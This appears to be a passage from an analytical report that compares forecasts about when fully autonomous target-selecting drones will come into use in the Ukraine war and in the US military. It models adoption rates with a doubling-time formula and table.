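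Savanevskyi thinks nobody can stop the development of full autonomy, because it would give whoever has it too large an advantage. He told the Ukrainian site LB.ua that a human should make the final decision to strike, but that Russia cares little for agreements requiring this. He compares stopping now to the United States giving up nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union kept building them. The comparison helps explain why neither side in this war will stop work on autonomy, but not how long that work will take. However, Washington and Moscow later agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals.

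### How earlier forecasts turned out

Brovdi's forecast failed because replacing pilots has taken longer than he thought, though he still expects autonomy. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, recalled the forecast about two and a half years into the full-scale war. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that the battlefield AI revolution was "not here yet", and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots that year. In September 2026 Brovdi, who now commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that the person who makes the decisions and flies the drone was still the key factor, according to the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal. In the same interview he warned that humanity was "losing control" of AI in war, TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* reports.

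When LB.ua asked Savanevskyi in October 2026 whether his own forecast still held, he said he could not comment. He added that full autonomy consists of navigation, detection, identification, tracking, the decision to attack and the attack itself, and that all six were advancing quickly. But a drone needs all of them, so it cannot be fully autonomous until the slowest to develop is ready. An engineer who sees five of the six working well may therefore expect full autonomy too soon.

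Fedorov seems to have been too cautious in saying that full autonomy was perhaps years away, if his later account is right. A year after that forecast, he claimed that Ukraine had already struck Crimea with a drone that chose its own targets. Shortly before that, as defence minister, he had called cheap drones that search for and destroy targets "the next step", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026). By his own account, Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone used in Crimea, so he may still be right that replacing operators will take years, even if such drones were first used sooner than he expected.

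The American record is similarly mixed. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, described a plan to field several thousand cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. The Pentagon's own deadline was August 2025, by which time it had delivered hundreds, according to Steckler's figures. Bajak also found little dispute among experts that the United States would soon have fully autonomous lethal weapons. They were right about the technology. Three years later, American forces have some weapons capable of full autonomy but officially use them as semi-autonomous ones, and there is no public evidence that American drones have been choosing their own targets in combat.

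If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U, Russia fielded its first fully autonomous drone about ten years before Vizilter's limit of 2035. The 2018 Rambler article that carried his forecast also claimed that a modern drone would never confuse a tank with a truck. Detectors still make such mistakes in 2026, so an army can evidently field an autonomous drone before its recognition software is reliable.

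The US Air Force expected people to move gradually from approving attacks to monitoring them as trust in the systems grew, not to keep control until 2047. According to the German magazine Computerwoche, it also expected people to be able to override a system instantly or change its level of autonomy during a mission. That requires a working link, but jamming often breaks the link in Ukraine, and the recovered Molniya drones had none. The planners did not foresee these conditions, in which armies most want autonomy.

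Oleh Fedoryshyn, research director of the Ukrainian robot maker DevDroid, says in RBC-Ukraine that the history of drones shows how primitive forecasts can be. People discuss one scenario, he says, and the real change comes from somewhere else.

These forecasts are too few and too unevenly reported to calculate an error rate. The ones with dates that proved too early were mostly about large numbers of drones or the end of piloting, but small numbers of autonomous drones appeared sooner than some people expected.

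### What the forecasters still disagree about

Much of the disagreement comes from using "control" for different decisions. There is almost no disagreement about who will choose the area and the class of target. Firsov expects people to set the parameters, the expert quoted by UNN expects an operator to guide the drone to the right area, and nobody in the table clearly predicts that software will soon decide where an army fights. Bohdan Dolintse, a Ukrainian weapons expert, told the government newspaper Uriadovyi Kurier that people set the rules and limits within which a system acts by itself, and that pilots will become mission managers. Someone could cite this as evidence either that human control will last or that it is ending.

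There is also little disagreement over piloting. The manufacturers, Firsov and Brovdi all expect software to do more of the flying, and they differ mainly over when. GovAI estimates that highly capable models will fit on drones in one to three years, which doesn't contradict those who expect operators to stay for other reasons.

Some statements about human control are recommendations rather than predictions. Irina Terekh of Fire Point told UNN that a human should make the final decision. Savanevskyi agrees but still expects Russia to remove the human from that decision. A manufacturer can sincerely oppose autonomous attacks and later build drones that carry them out because its enemy has done so.

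The remaining disagreement is about individual targets. Beskrestnov expects strike drones to choose their own soon, while the manufacturers expect people to keep confirming targets for years. Both could be right if long-range drones choose their own targets and reconnaissance drones near the front send theirs to an operator, but they cannot both be right about a long-range drone that is being jammed. Cooper and Petraeus would also contradict each other if American forces had a network by 2030 that directed weapons with almost no human involvement.

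Beskrestnov and the expert quoted by UNN also make different assumptions about commanders, so better software alone won't resolve their disagreement. Beskrestnov assumes that an army with a working system will use it, while the expert assumes that the danger to friendly troops and civilians will hold the army back. Beskrestnov's assumption looks stronger far behind the front, where friendly fire is less of a danger.

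### From first use to common use

Years can pass between the first use of drones that select their own targets and their common use, when a large share of an army's drones work this way. First use requires only one attack, but its date depends on which weapons count. American torpedoes were homing in on the sound of German submarines in 1943, and the Harpy was seeking out radars in the early 1990s. For drones that recognise targets with a camera, the first use may have been Ukraine's reported test in 2024 or the V2U in 2025. TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* describes such weapons as already in limited use and approaching widespread use.

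McAuliffe's forecast is for a stage between the first use of fully autonomous drones and their common use. Even 5,000 such drones a year would be about 0.25 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine built in 2024. Her forecast could therefore be correct while people still chose the target in more than 99 per cent of attacks.

Figures for "AI drones" can overstate how common autonomy is. According to the Ukrainian magazine Focus, Ukraine's defence ministry said in August 2026 that its units were using more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision, and that it wanted all front-line drones to have such capabilities. The ministry could reach that goal without any drone choosing its own target, because navigation and terminal guidance also count as AI capabilities. Focus reports that the operator still makes the final choice.

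How long the change takes depends mostly on the rate of growth:

years until a given share = years per doubling × log₂(future share ÷ present share)

If an army launches 2 million drones in a year and 200 of them choose their own targets, that is 1 in 10,000. The figure of 200 is invented because no reliable count exists. The share would have to double between six and seven times to reach 1 in 100, and about twelve times to reach half.

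| Time for the share to double | Until 1 in 100 | Until half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 6.1 years |
| 12 months | 6.6 years | 12.3 years |

The first row matches a figure that Savanevskyi attributes to Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, which reported that the use of drones with autonomy had grown tenfold in six months. That figure covers every kind of autonomy. Growth this fast cannot last, because a share that has reached 20 per cent can grow at most fivefold.

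The spread of terminal guidance may be a better basis for estimating the pace. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, and NORDA Dynamics had supplied 50,000 modules by the end of 2025. These figures measure different things, but fivefold growth in 12 to 18 months would mean doubling every five to eight months. At that pace, the drones in the example would make up 1 in 100 after three to four years and half after five to eight years. If their present share were ten times as high, they would reach each level about one and a half to two years sooner.

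Adoption may be uneven. Savanevskyi says soldiers often hesitate to try a new system until early users recommend it, but he expects Russia to scale up very quickly once it has stable software. If an army's drones already have the necessary computer and camera, a software update could upgrade thousands of them in a month.
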